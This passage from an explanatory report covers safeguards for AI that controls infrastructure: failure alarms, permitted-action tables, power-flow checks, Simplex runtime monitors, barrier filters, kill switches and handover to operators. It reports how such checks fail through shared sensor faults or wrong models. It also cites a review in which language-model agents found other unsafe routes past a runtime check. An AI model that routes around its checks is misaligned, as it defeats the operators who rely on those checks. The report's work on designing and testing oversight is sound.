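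In the 2023 competition, agents ran the whole 118-substation grid and had to warn of any line loss in the next hour that they might not be able to handle. Artelys, the winner, reports in *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) that it scored 61.13 for these alerts, against 48.97 and 46.55 for the next two. The runner-up was slightly better at running the grid, so the alerts decided the result. Artelys also tested its agent on a more realistic simulator, where its score fell from 66.24 to 61.74 and recovered to 63.29 after retraining. That score left out the alerts, so the test doesn't show whether they still predicted the agent's failures.

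Some agents hand over control when they are unsure. Zhang's agent hands over to a conventional optimiser when its neural networks disagree too much. With a threshold meant to catch 90% of the serious cases, it handed over in 75.8% of the test episodes, which removed 94.0% of the excess cost from broken grid limits. With a threshold meant to catch 80%, it handed over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess cost. If the agent handed over that often in normal operation, the owner would mostly be running the conventional optimiser.

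### The alarm in AI4REALNET

The European project AI4REALNET has developed the idea further. Its open-source software includes AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure*, which predicts whether an agent could cope with the loss of a particular line over the coming hour.

The software forecasts load and generation an hour ahead, and a second model estimates how far the forecast is likely to be off. Another neural network learns to imitate an expert agent and measures how unfamiliar the current grid state is. For each of the *K* possible actions it produces a number *α*, which grows with the evidence for that action, and the unfamiliarity is

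$$u=\frac{K}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

With four actions and *α* = 1 for each, *u* is 1, meaning the network has no relevant experience. If one *α* rises to 37 and the others stay at 1, *u* falls to 4/40, or 0.1. To create training examples, the software disconnects critical lines in the forecast grid and records whether the grid fails. A classifier trained on these examples predicts failure from the state of the grid, the likely forecast error and the unfamiliarity *u*.

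Operators wouldn't have to interpret *u* themselves. One language model turns the results into short rules for each line, a second criticises them, and ordinary software translates the rules into English. One rule predicts failure if a line is loaded to at least 65%, unfamiliarity is at least 0.79 and the uncertainty of the generation forecast is at most 0.34. An engineer can read this and ask why a more certain forecast should make failure more likely.

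But the published English version of that rule gives the unfamiliarity as at *most* 0.79. An operator who relied on it would expect trouble in familiar situations and feel safe in unfamiliar ones. This step used no language model, so ordinary translation software needs checking too.

The project's description of the alarm gives no rates of missed failures or false alarms. In *AINETUS*, a set of slides from February 2026, Bessa wrote that the project planned to integrate its components on a computer at RTE that April and publish releases until March 2027. For now, the evidence for such alarms comes from simulated grids. TenneT's operators use GridOptions in a real control room, but it still lacked a measure of its own uncertainty when *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed it.

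## What checks an AI's action before it reaches the equipment?

An AI can report high confidence and a sensible reason for an action that would damage the equipment. Owners who use active AI therefore need checks that use only the command and the state of the plant. These checks can block or replace the command before a valve or breaker moves.

Take a fictitious water tank whose level must not exceed 10 m. Its rim is at 10.3 m, and an AI controls the inlet valve. A command from the AI could pass through five layers, in this order:

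| Layer | What it checks | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted-action list | Whether the AI may give this kind of command | The AI may set the inlet valve but not switch off the level alarm |
| Limits on values and rates | Whether the number is in range and the change is gradual | Valve between 0 and 80% open, moving at most 5 percentage points a minute |
| Simulation | What state the plant would be in afterwards | A model forecasts the level for the next six hours |
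| Runtime monitor | Whether a simple, trusted controller could still recover | The trusted controller takes over the valve at 9.5 m |
| Safety instrumented system | Whether a measurement has reached its limit | A separate float switch closes a separate valve at 10 m |

### Permitted commands, values and rates

The first two layers are ordinary software that compares a command with a table. The Greek grid assistant has such a layer, which also holds some requests until the operator approves them. The table can depend on the state of the plant. For example, an interlock stops a lift from moving while its doors are open. The specimen report's check for a crew at work in the substation serves the same purpose.

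Limits on how fast a setting can change matter because a sudden change can do harm even if the old and new settings are both allowed. For example, closing a valve too fast can send a damaging pressure wave through a pipe. An AI can still reach a bad setting in small permitted steps. A table of fixed limits also can't show whether opening a particular power line is safe at a given moment, because that depends on how much power the other lines are carrying.

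### Calculating the consequences first

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested a program that runs a power-flow calculation before it releases a command to the grid. The program accepts four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some of the load, or do nothing. After checking the command's form and range, it applies the command to a copy of the current grid state and solves a DC load flow, the simplified calculation described earlier. It releases the command only if the network stays in one piece and all lines, generators and load cuts stay within their limits. Otherwise it sends nothing to the equipment and gives the operator a list of the limits the command would have broken.

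The study used a standard test network with 14 buses, five generators and 20 branches. A random program took the place of a language model and proposed one action in each of 1,000 trials. In half of the trials, it was set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time, to represent an AI that an attacker has manipulated. Of the 1,000 proposals, 461 were unsafe. Of these, 330 would have overloaded a line, 66 would have split the network and 65 would have disconnected too much load. A check of form and range alone released all 461, because the study used only well-formed commands. The full check released none of them and blocked no safe action.

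The perfect score shows only that the program applies its own rules correctly, because the calculation that checks the actions also decided which ones counted as unsafe. Rafy therefore repeated the test with errors in the program's picture of the grid, which gives a better idea of how the check might perform in practice.

| Error | Unsafe actions released at 5% error | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
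| Each load differs from its measured value by up to this much | 1.9% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Every line can carry this much less than the program assumes | 10.2% | 16.9% | 30.1% |

Errors in the loads partly cancel out, but an error in all the line ratings shifts every result in the same direction. Such an error is plausible because overhead lines can carry less current on a hot, windless day. An owner could enter lower ratings to be safe, but the program would then block some harmless actions.

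Rafy also proves that no released command can break the programmed limits if three assumptions hold: every command goes through the check, the equipment acts only on released commands, and the model predicts the relevant results exactly. A vendor's remote connection that can operate a breaker directly would violate the first two. The third would fail if the control system recorded an open breaker as closed, because the calculation would then describe a different grid from the real one.

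The check took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases, but the network was very small and its line ratings were invented. The check did not cover voltages, stability or the loss of another line, all of which an operator would want to know about before opening the coupler in the specimen report. It also considered only one command at a time.

A series of commands is harder to check than a single command. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents and found that runtime checks give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. In one of the studies, a check blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions. The agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has repeated this study for infrastructure.

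One remedy is to check the whole plan first. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) had language models write a complete plan for tasks such as cancelling an airline reservation, and verified it against the company's rules before the first step. A monitor then checked each step. The agents broke none of the formal rules in 207 tasks and succeeded 1.7 times as often as with the best alternative. When the monitor blocked a step, the plan gave the agent another way forward. On a grid, the equivalent would be to simulate a whole switching sequence in order, including the states between steps.

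Blocking a command is safe only if the plant can stay as it is. In the specimen report, the line goes over its limit at about 14:18 if nobody acts, so a check that rejects every proposal would not prevent the overload. The next layer must therefore be able to take an action of its own.

### Switching to a trusted controller

Runtime assurance means monitoring an untrusted controller while it runs and switching to a trusted one before the plant crosses a safety limit. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed to let factories upgrade their control software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a demonstration in which a computer balanced an upright pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the control software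 while it ran and put in any bugs they liked. Control of the pendulum never became worse than under the original software.

Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using two programs that sort a list, a fast one that has not been proven correct and a slow one that has. The fast program runs first, under a time limit, and can only rearrange the items. A simple check then tests whether the list is in order. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

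A control command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Simplex therefore checks whether the command would leave the plant in a state from which the trusted controller could recover. If so, Simplex lets the command through, even if it is a poor one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller is backed up by a simpler one based on the well-understood control laws of the 747. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the simpler controller can handle.

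Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, show why the switch has to come early. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest possible braking, the car can still stop only if

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car traveling at 100 miles an hour (45 m/s) with braking of 8 m/s² needs about 125 m to stop. The monitor must switch control to the brakes before the car gets that close to the wall.

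Real monitors need a further margin because they check the plant only at intervals. A common way to calculate this margin, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to multiply the fastest possible rate of change by the time between checks. Suppose the AI can fill the tank at up to 2 m per hour, the monitor checks the level every six minutes, and the trusted controller needs twelve minutes to close the valve at a steady speed.

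| Allowance | Calculation | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Rise between two checks | 2 m/h × 0.1 h | 0.2 m |
| Rise while the valve closes | half of 2 m/h × 0.2 h | 0.2 m |
| Error of the level gauge | assumed | 0.1 m |
| Switching level | 10 − 0.5 m | 9.5 m |

A monitor set to trigger at 9.9 m would detect the problem too late. If the valve sticks and takes an hour to close, 9.5 m is also too late, so the owner has to measure how fast the backup actually works.

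Switching too early is also a problem, because plant operators might disable a monitor that keeps taking over from the AI for no visible reason. F-16 fighter jets have a runtime assurance system that rolls the aircraft level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system recovered it. During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The engineers therefore asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

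Traditionally, engineers prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks at runtime, so that even a neural network can serve as the backup. Hobbs and colleagues explain the general idea. The backup proposes a complete path to a known safe condition, and the system accepts a new command only if such a path exists after that command. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one it checked. This method still requires an accurate model of how the plant will move along that path.

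### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex lets the AI fill the tank at full speed until 9.5 m and then takes the valve away from it. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a formula *h* for the distance to the limit, and the system restricts how fast that distance may shrink. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the general condition, which in its simplest form is

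$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

For the tank, *h* is 10 m minus the level. The engineer chooses *α*, here 0.5 per hour. At a level of 9 m, *h* is 1 m, so it may shrink by at most 0.5 m per hour, and the level may rise by no more than that. If the AI proposes a rise of 2 m per hour, the filter picks the permitted value closest to the proposal:

$$u = \min(u_{\text{AI}},\ \alpha h) = \min(2,\ 0.5 \times 1) = 0.5 \text{ m per hour}$$

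| Level | Distance to the limit | Permitted rise | Result if the AI proposes 2 m per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 m | 2 m/h | Unchanged |
| 8 m | 2 m | 1 m/h | Reduced to 1 |
| 9 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/h | Reduced to 0.5 |
| 9.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.05 m/h | Reduced to 0.05 |

If the AI keeps commanding a rise of 2 m per hour, the level goes from 9 m to 9.39 m after one hour and 9.63 m after two. It approaches 10 m but never reaches it. If a disturbance pushes the level to 10.2 m, *h* becomes −0.2 and the condition requires the level to fall by at least 0.1 m per hour, so the filter also brings the level back toward 10 m.

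The condition helps only if some available command can satisfy it. Suppose storm water enters through another pipe and raises the level by 1 m per hour, while the outlet can lower it by only 0.3 m per hour. Even with the inlet closed, the level rises by 0.7 m per hour, more than the 0.5 permitted at 9 m. The formula also leaves out any delay in the valve's response. If the valve takes twelve minutes to close, the engineer has to include that delay in the formula or choose a smaller *α*.

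*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this type of filter on a modified F-16. The filter keeps calculating whether a backup manoeuvre would still return the aircraft to normal flight within all its limits, and mixes in more of that manoeuvre as the margin shrinks. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the jet stayed within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position, although the pilot sometimes deliberately tried to break them. This is strong evidence that such filters can work on real equipment, but the filter supervised a human pilot, not an AI.

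The evidence for power grids comes from simulation. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) presents filters for inverters, the devices that connect solar parks and batteries to the grid. When a power station fails and the frequency drops, each filter changes its inverter's output to keep the frequency within limits. The filters use only the local frequency and its rate of change, because an ideal filter would need data from the whole network and could not act in time. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese tested them on a detailed simulation of a standard 39-bus network.

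This approximation no longer guarantees that the frequency stays within its limits. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese instead calculate how far it could stray, given measurement errors and the filter's delay. They also analyse what happens when an inverter has no spare power and so cannot raise its output when the filter commands it to. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) adds that calculating a rate of change from a noisy frequency signal amplifies the noise. The article treats barrier filters for grid commands as a possible research direction, so owners cannot yet rely on them as established practice.

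### The independent protective system

The safety instrumented system does not check the AI's command. In the tank, it consists of a float switch, its own simple logic and a second valve, and it acts whenever the water reaches 10 m, whatever the cause. It needs no model of the plant or information about the AI. But its response is crude, since it may cut off the supply to a whole district when a small correction an hour earlier would have been enough.

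An AI can also reduce the protection this layer gives by triggering it too often. Suppose the float switch fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the level reaches 10 m once a year, the owner can expect one overflow per century. If the AI lets the level reach 10 m every week, the owner can expect an overflow about every two years, even though the switch is as reliable as before. Owners should therefore count how often the AI brings the plant to the limit and treat each occasion as a failure of the earlier layers.

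On a power grid, the last layer, protective devices, can also spread an overload. These devices disconnect an overloaded line to prevent damage, but its power then flows over other lines. In the specimen report, this would push Cedar–Birch to 115% of its limit. The earlier checks therefore matter more on a grid than in a tank, where closing the inlet usually ends the danger.

### Proving a network's behaviour in advance

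Engineers can also try to prove, before installation, that a neural network will never give certain commands. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports such proofs for 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network uses the speed and course of its own aircraft and a nearby one to advise whether to stay on course or turn. A proof can cover every combination of speed and course, which no number of test flights could do. One proof showed that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and another showed that it is never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

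The difficulty comes from the network's nodes. Most calculate max(0, *x*), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each case is simple, but a program that tried both for all 300 nodes of an ACAS Xu network would have to check 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Reluplex splits a node into its two cases only when necessary, and many nodes never need splitting. Earlier tools could handle only about 10 to 20 such nodes.

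Current tools first calculate a range for each node and then split the problem where the ranges are too wide. Take a tiny fictitious network that sets the tank's rise in metres per hour from one input *x* between 0 and 2:

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1)$$

An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so a simple range calculation gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the limit. The tool then splits the input at 1. Below 1, the second term is zero and *y* is at most 1. Above 1, both terms are positive and *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The rise therefore never exceeds 1 m per hour, which is within the 1.5 limit. A large network may need a very large number of these splits.

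*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition in which researchers compare their verification tools. Its test problems range from the old ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image-recognition network with about 138 million parameters. A typical problem is to determine whether tiny changes to one picture can change its label, so including a network of that size doesn't mean the tools can prove everything an owner might want to know about it. Such narrow input ranges leave most nodes in a single known case, which makes size alone a poor guide to difficulty. All the problems in a set must fit into six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes each for a set of 100.

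Ladner and colleagues write that neural network verification "remains an open problem". For an owner, proofs that cover a wide range of conditions are most realistic for small controllers with a few sensor inputs.

Rounding is a further problem because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could find a "counterexample" to it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must lie exactly within the stated range. If its output misses a limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against another tool that proved the property. A result very close to a limit can depend on the software that runs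 the network, so an owner should prove a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs.

A proof about the network also doesn't cover the sensors or the physical process. The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the network's advice, so an aircraft that turns too slowly could still collide. Engineers have to repeat the proof after retraining the network, whereas a runtime monitor works with any controller.

### Google's cooling controller

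Google combined several kinds of check when it let an AI directly control the cooling of some of its data centres in 2018. An earlier version had only recommended settings, which operators reviewed and applied themselves. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe the new system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, a blog post from Google's AI company DeepMind. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system then chose the most efficient combination that met the safety limits.

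Google's AI for data centre cooling estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It then checked the chosen action in the cloud against limits that the operators had set, and the local control system at the data centre checked it again against its own limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the usual rule-based controls then took over. Google also confined the AI to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for safety. The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months.

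The local check is the most useful part of this design for other owners, because it keeps working if the cloud software sends a bad command or the connection fails. The post gives no figures on how often either check rejected an action, or on whether high-confidence actions turned out better than low-confidence ones. The savings are good evidence that the AI controlled the cooling well, but not that the checks would have caught a dangerous command.

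DeepMind and Google later took the approach to other companies' buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) report live tests with Trane, a maker of building controls, at two facilities, where energy use fell by about 9% and 13%. One of the main difficulties was keeping the AI within the facilities' limits. Cooling also allows fairly slow decisions. Google's data centres needed a new one only every five minutes, whereas the frequency filters for power grids have to act within seconds.

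### When one fault defeats several layers

If two layers of checks each miss one unsafe command in 100, and their errors are independent, one in 10,000 gets past both. But if a faulty sensor causes both layers to miss the command in one case out of 200, about one unsafe command in 200 gets past them, roughly 50 times as many. A third layer that uses the same sensor would hardly lower that rate.

Suppose the tank's level gauge reads 0.5 m too low, so it shows 9 m when the water is at 9.5 m. The simulation starts from the wrong level, and the barrier filter permits a rise of 0.5 m per hour instead of the 0.25 m per hour it would permit at the true level. If the AI keeps sending commands to add water, the true level passes 10 m after about 83 minutes and the rim after a little over three hours, while the gauge still shows less than 10 m. Every calculation is correct for the level on the gauge.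 Only the float switch can stop the overflow, because it doesn't use the gauge.

A wrong model can do similar damage. Owners may use the same digital twin to train the AI, simulate its commands and calculate when the backup must take over. If the twin assumes that a valve closes in two minutes and the real one needs twelve, the AI will act too late, its commands will still pass the simulation, and the monitor will switch to the backup too late. In Rafy's test, a single check quickly got worse when its line ratings were wrong, and a second check with the same ratings would have released the same commands. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a safety guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from its model.

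The layers can also share a computer. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if an operating system fault crashes the trusted controller or the program that decides when to switch, Simplex no longer protects the plant. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that moves both to a separate chip, where faults on the AI's processor can't reach them. Sha says the trusted part must also run on time, since a correct command that arrives late may be useless.

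Sha and colleagues note that three computers running identical programs will all make the same design error, so a vote among them won't catch it. They propose using different programs, whose outputs may differ as long as each keeps the plant within its limits. For an owner, this means using a second sensor of a different type and a check whose model comes from someone other than the AI's developer.

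Software can catch some sensor faults by testing whether a reading is missing, outdated or physically impossible. The F-16's system does not start a recovery if a part it depends on has failed, because a false attitude reading could make it pull the aircraft into the ground. The pilot then flies without that protection and needs to know it. A plant's monitor that loses its level gauge may also act on false data if it keeps running, but switching it off leaves the AI unsupervised, so it is usually safer to take control away from the AI.

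Owners can look for shared faults before the AI goes live. On a simulator, an engineer can lower the gauge reading by half a metre, slow the valve or stop the main computer, and record which layers still respond. In the tank example, the low reading would leave only the float switch working. The owner would know that this switch needs regular testing, and that nobody should replace it with a signal from the gauge to save money.

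## How is the AI switched off, and what takes over?

The float switch can stop the tank from overflowing, but it doesn't switch off the AI, which will keep sending commands to the inlet valve. Someone who then asks for "the kill switch" could mean any of four things.

| Action | In the tank | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the machine | Close the inlet | No more water comes in. The AI keeps running. |
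| Disconnect the AI from control | Turn a selector so that a conventional controller sets the valve | The supply continues. The AI can still read data. |
| Revoke the AI's permissions | Block the AI's account in the control system | New commands fail. The valve stays where the last one left it. |
| Shut down the AI's computers | Cut power to the servers | The commands cease. Again the valve stays where it was. |

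Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, stops an AI agent by revoking its permissions. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This works well for an office agent that sends emails, but in the tank it could leave the valve 80% open with nothing controlling it.

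Shutting down the computers has the same flaw, and it is harder to do when a large AI runs on many machines. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips work only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing it would stop the AI. A plant that depended on such an AI would still need something else to control the valve.

Engineers solve this with a watchdog timer. The AI sends a short signal every few seconds, and if the signal doesn't arrive, a local controller takes over. The watchdog can't detect bad commands from an AI that still sends its signal on time, so the operator also needs the selector. The selector is usually the best first choice because it removes the AI from control and keeps the water flowing.

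### Emergency stops and safe states

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), a since-withdrawn edition of its emergency-stop standard, defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action sets off. The stop must override everything else the machine is doing, and no start command may work until someone resets it by hand. The reset only permits a restart, which needs a separate command.

Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains the three categories of stop.

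| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the machine coasts to a halt | Pulling the plug |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then power goes off | A drive slows a motor before releasing it |
| 2 | The machine stops under power, and power stays on | A normal pause in production |

An emergency stop must be category 0, which cuts the power immediately, or category 1, which brings the machine to a stop and then cuts the power. Category 1 is better for a machine with a heavy flywheel, which could keep spinning for a long time if the power were cut before it was braked. Category 2 doesn't qualify because it leaves the power on, so the machine could start again.

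ISO's emergency stop requirements exclude machines for which a stop would not lessen the risk. A metal press is safe once its ram is still and its power is off, but much of the infrastructure in this report can't be made safe by switching it off. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it lands. Switching off a power grid cuts power to hospitals and water pumps. A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is around 200 megawatts. A day later it is still around 15 megawatts, so the fuel still needs cooling.

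The safe state for these systems is a way of operating that needs working equipment. Whether a state is safe may also depend on the circumstances. A stationary train is normally safe, but not in a burning tunnel. In the specimen report, leaving the coupler closed is safe only until about 14:18. Owners should therefore record how long each state stays safe and which pumps, power supplies and sensors it needs.

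### Returning to conventional control

CISA and its partners ask owners to set thresholds at which a plant goes back to its non-AI system, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. They also want the plant's existing safety and incident plans to include the procedure for bypassing or replacing the AI. They don't suggest figures for the thresholds, since these depend on the process.

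One sensible threshold for switching off the AI is the performance of whatever would take over. At Swissgrid, that would be the operators' average forecast error of 81 megawatts. If the autopilot's error stayed above this for several hours, Swissgrid would have little reason to keep it in control, although on a difficult day the operators might also have exceeded their average error. Other triggers, such as missing readings or repeated corrections by a safety filter, should end AI control at once, without this comparison.

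The transfer itself can do damage. Suppose the tank's conventional controller sets the valve opening *u*, in percent, from the error *e*, which is the target level minus the actual level:

$$u = K e + I$$

*K* is a fixed gain, here 20 percentage points per metre. *I* is a running correction the controller builds up from past errors. The target is 8 m, the level is 8.5 m, and the AI has the valve 60% open. If the controller last ran a month ago and still holds *I* = 30, its first output will be 20 × (−0.5) + 30 = 20%. The valve would move from 60% to 20% at full speed, which could damage the pipe.

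To avoid this, the idle controller keeps recalculating *I* from the valve's real position:

$$I = u_{\text{AI}} - K e = 60 + 10 = 70$$

The trusted controller's first output is then 60%, the valve's current position, and it closes the valve gradually from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer, and it should not delay a necessary correction. If the AI has brought the level to 9.5 m, the trusted controller should close the valve from its current position as quickly as the pipe allows.

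To avoid repeated switching, the AI should regain control at a lower level than the one at which it was disconnected, an approach called hysteresis. If it regained control as soon as the level dropped below 9.5 m, it could refill the last centimetre in 18 seconds, and the monitor would disconnect it again at the next check. The valve would wear out, and the operator would see control switch several times an hour. If the AI gets the valve back only below 8.5 m, it needs at least half an hour to reach 9.5 m again.

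Hysteresis slows the cycle but doesn't remove its cause. The system should therefore stay on conventional control after, for example, a second disconnection in one day, until a person decides otherwise. Any operator should be able to disconnect the AI without giving a reason. Reconnecting it is less urgent, so the owner can reserve that for a shift supervisor who has heard from an engineer what went wrong. The AI should not be able to reconnect itself.

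### Will the stop work?

A stop function needs to be independent of the AI it stops. Control Design's experts say the standards rule out a button on a touchscreen. An emergency stop must be a physical device that latches when pressed and stays latched until someone releases it. One of the experts thinks a software version might be acceptable on a dedicated safety network, but knows of no suitable product. A "Disconnect AI" button on the AI's own screen is convenient for routine use, but it may freeze when the AI does.

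The owner can test independence on a simulator first and then at the plant on a quiet day. An engineer can freeze the AI's computer, unplug its network cable, or let it keep sending commands after the disconnection, and check each time that the valve responds only to the conventional controller.

The test should also measure the delay between the decision to stop the AI and the actual stop. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), a software engineer's blog post, points out that harm accumulates during this interval and that teams seldom measure it. The time before the decision matters too. Axios reports that under OpenAI's new procedure for its own agents, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At 2 m per hour, the level in the tank would rise from 9.5 m to the rim in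 24 minutes, which is less time than this procedure allows.

Engineers describe the reliability of a rarely used stop by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when someone needs it. The faults that matter most are dangerous and undetected, such as a shut-off valve that has stuck open. Since the valve is normally open anyway, nobody notices until the next test or the next emergency. If such faults occur at a rate *λ* per hour and the tests are *T* hours apart, the probability of a hidden fault rises from zero just after a test to about *λT* just before the next one. The average is half of that. With one such failure per million hours and a yearly test,

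$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{10^{-6} \times 8760}{2} \approx 0.0044$$

At one failure in a million hours, or one in 114 years, this stop would fail in about one of every 228 emergencies. Its reliability depends as much on the interval between tests as on the quality of the valve.

| Testing | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| Complete test every three months | 0.0011 |
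| Complete test every year | 0.0044 |
| Complete test every five years | 0.022 |
| Yearly test that finds 80% of faults; an overhaul every ten years finds the rest | 0.012 |

The situation in the last row is common. A technician who presses the button and sees the right lamp light up has tested the button and the wiring, but the valve may still be stuck. In IEC 61508, the general international standard for such protective systems, the range from 0.001 to 0.01 is the second of four safety levels. The incomplete test alone would put this stop in the lowest level.

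The button, the logic and the valve can each fail, and when their probabilities of failure are small, the probability that the stop fails is roughly their sum. The formula also assumes that faults occur at random, but a programming error that makes the logic ignore the command will defeat the stop every time, however often the hardware passes its test. The calculation also leaves out the operator. If an operator fails to press the button in time in one emergency out of ten, the stop as a whole fails in slightly more than one out of ten, and a better valve will hardly help. This is the main reason the float switch acts without an operator.

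### The person who takes over

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot, which was conventional automation, not AI, disconnected because it no longer had reliable airspeed readings. The flight controls also switched to a mode without their normal protection against stalling, which is when the wings lose lift. A pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

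France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its final report (2012) that the speed readings had been wrong for only about a minute. Keeping the nose angle and engine thrust near their usual settings would have kept the aircraft flying until the correct readings returned. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. They had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the measured speed became extremely low and resumed when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

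The autopilot did what its designers intended, and a failed sensor is a good reason to disconnect an AI too. But the person who takes over has the same bad readings and may also lack the protections that normally limit mistakes. At the moment of transfer, a control-room display should show which reading is suspect, where the valve is, which controller is moving it and which protections no longer work. Letting the conventional controller take over first is even better, because it gives the operator some time to think.

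Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that control-room operators need to practise working out what the plant is doing, as well as doing occasional drills in operating valves by hand.

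Some evidence about AI in particular comes from a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed as well. An owner could make a similar comparison by testing operators on a simulator before introducing the AI and again a year later. Where an autopilot makes nearly all the activations, as at Swissgrid, operators get little ordinary practice unless the owner schedules shifts without it.

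The broadest figures on readiness come from a yearly survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. For the latest edition, which Christopher (2026) presented in November in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*, SANS asked 696 people who work in industrial security whether their organisation could run its critical operations safely by hand for more than 48 hours. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports that 15% said it was fully capable of this, 34% said partially capable, and 40% did not know.

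The question was about losing the entire central control system. An operator who disconnects an AI normally keeps the screens and conventional controllers, so more than 15% of plants can probably do without their AI. The survey is a better guide to what happens when an attack or computer failure disables the screens and controllers too. The figures are respondents' own estimates, and the survey's sponsors were seven vendors, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks.

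The 40% who didn't know are perhaps more worrying, because they could find out by running a test. Only 29% of organisations test their plans for such disruptions at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. In a separate, smaller survey reported in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026), every security executive who answered expected production to continue if the office network were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Christopher commented that an assumption like this isn't a capability until it has been tested. Yet only 58% of their programmes require plant managers and frontline operators to attend the drills.

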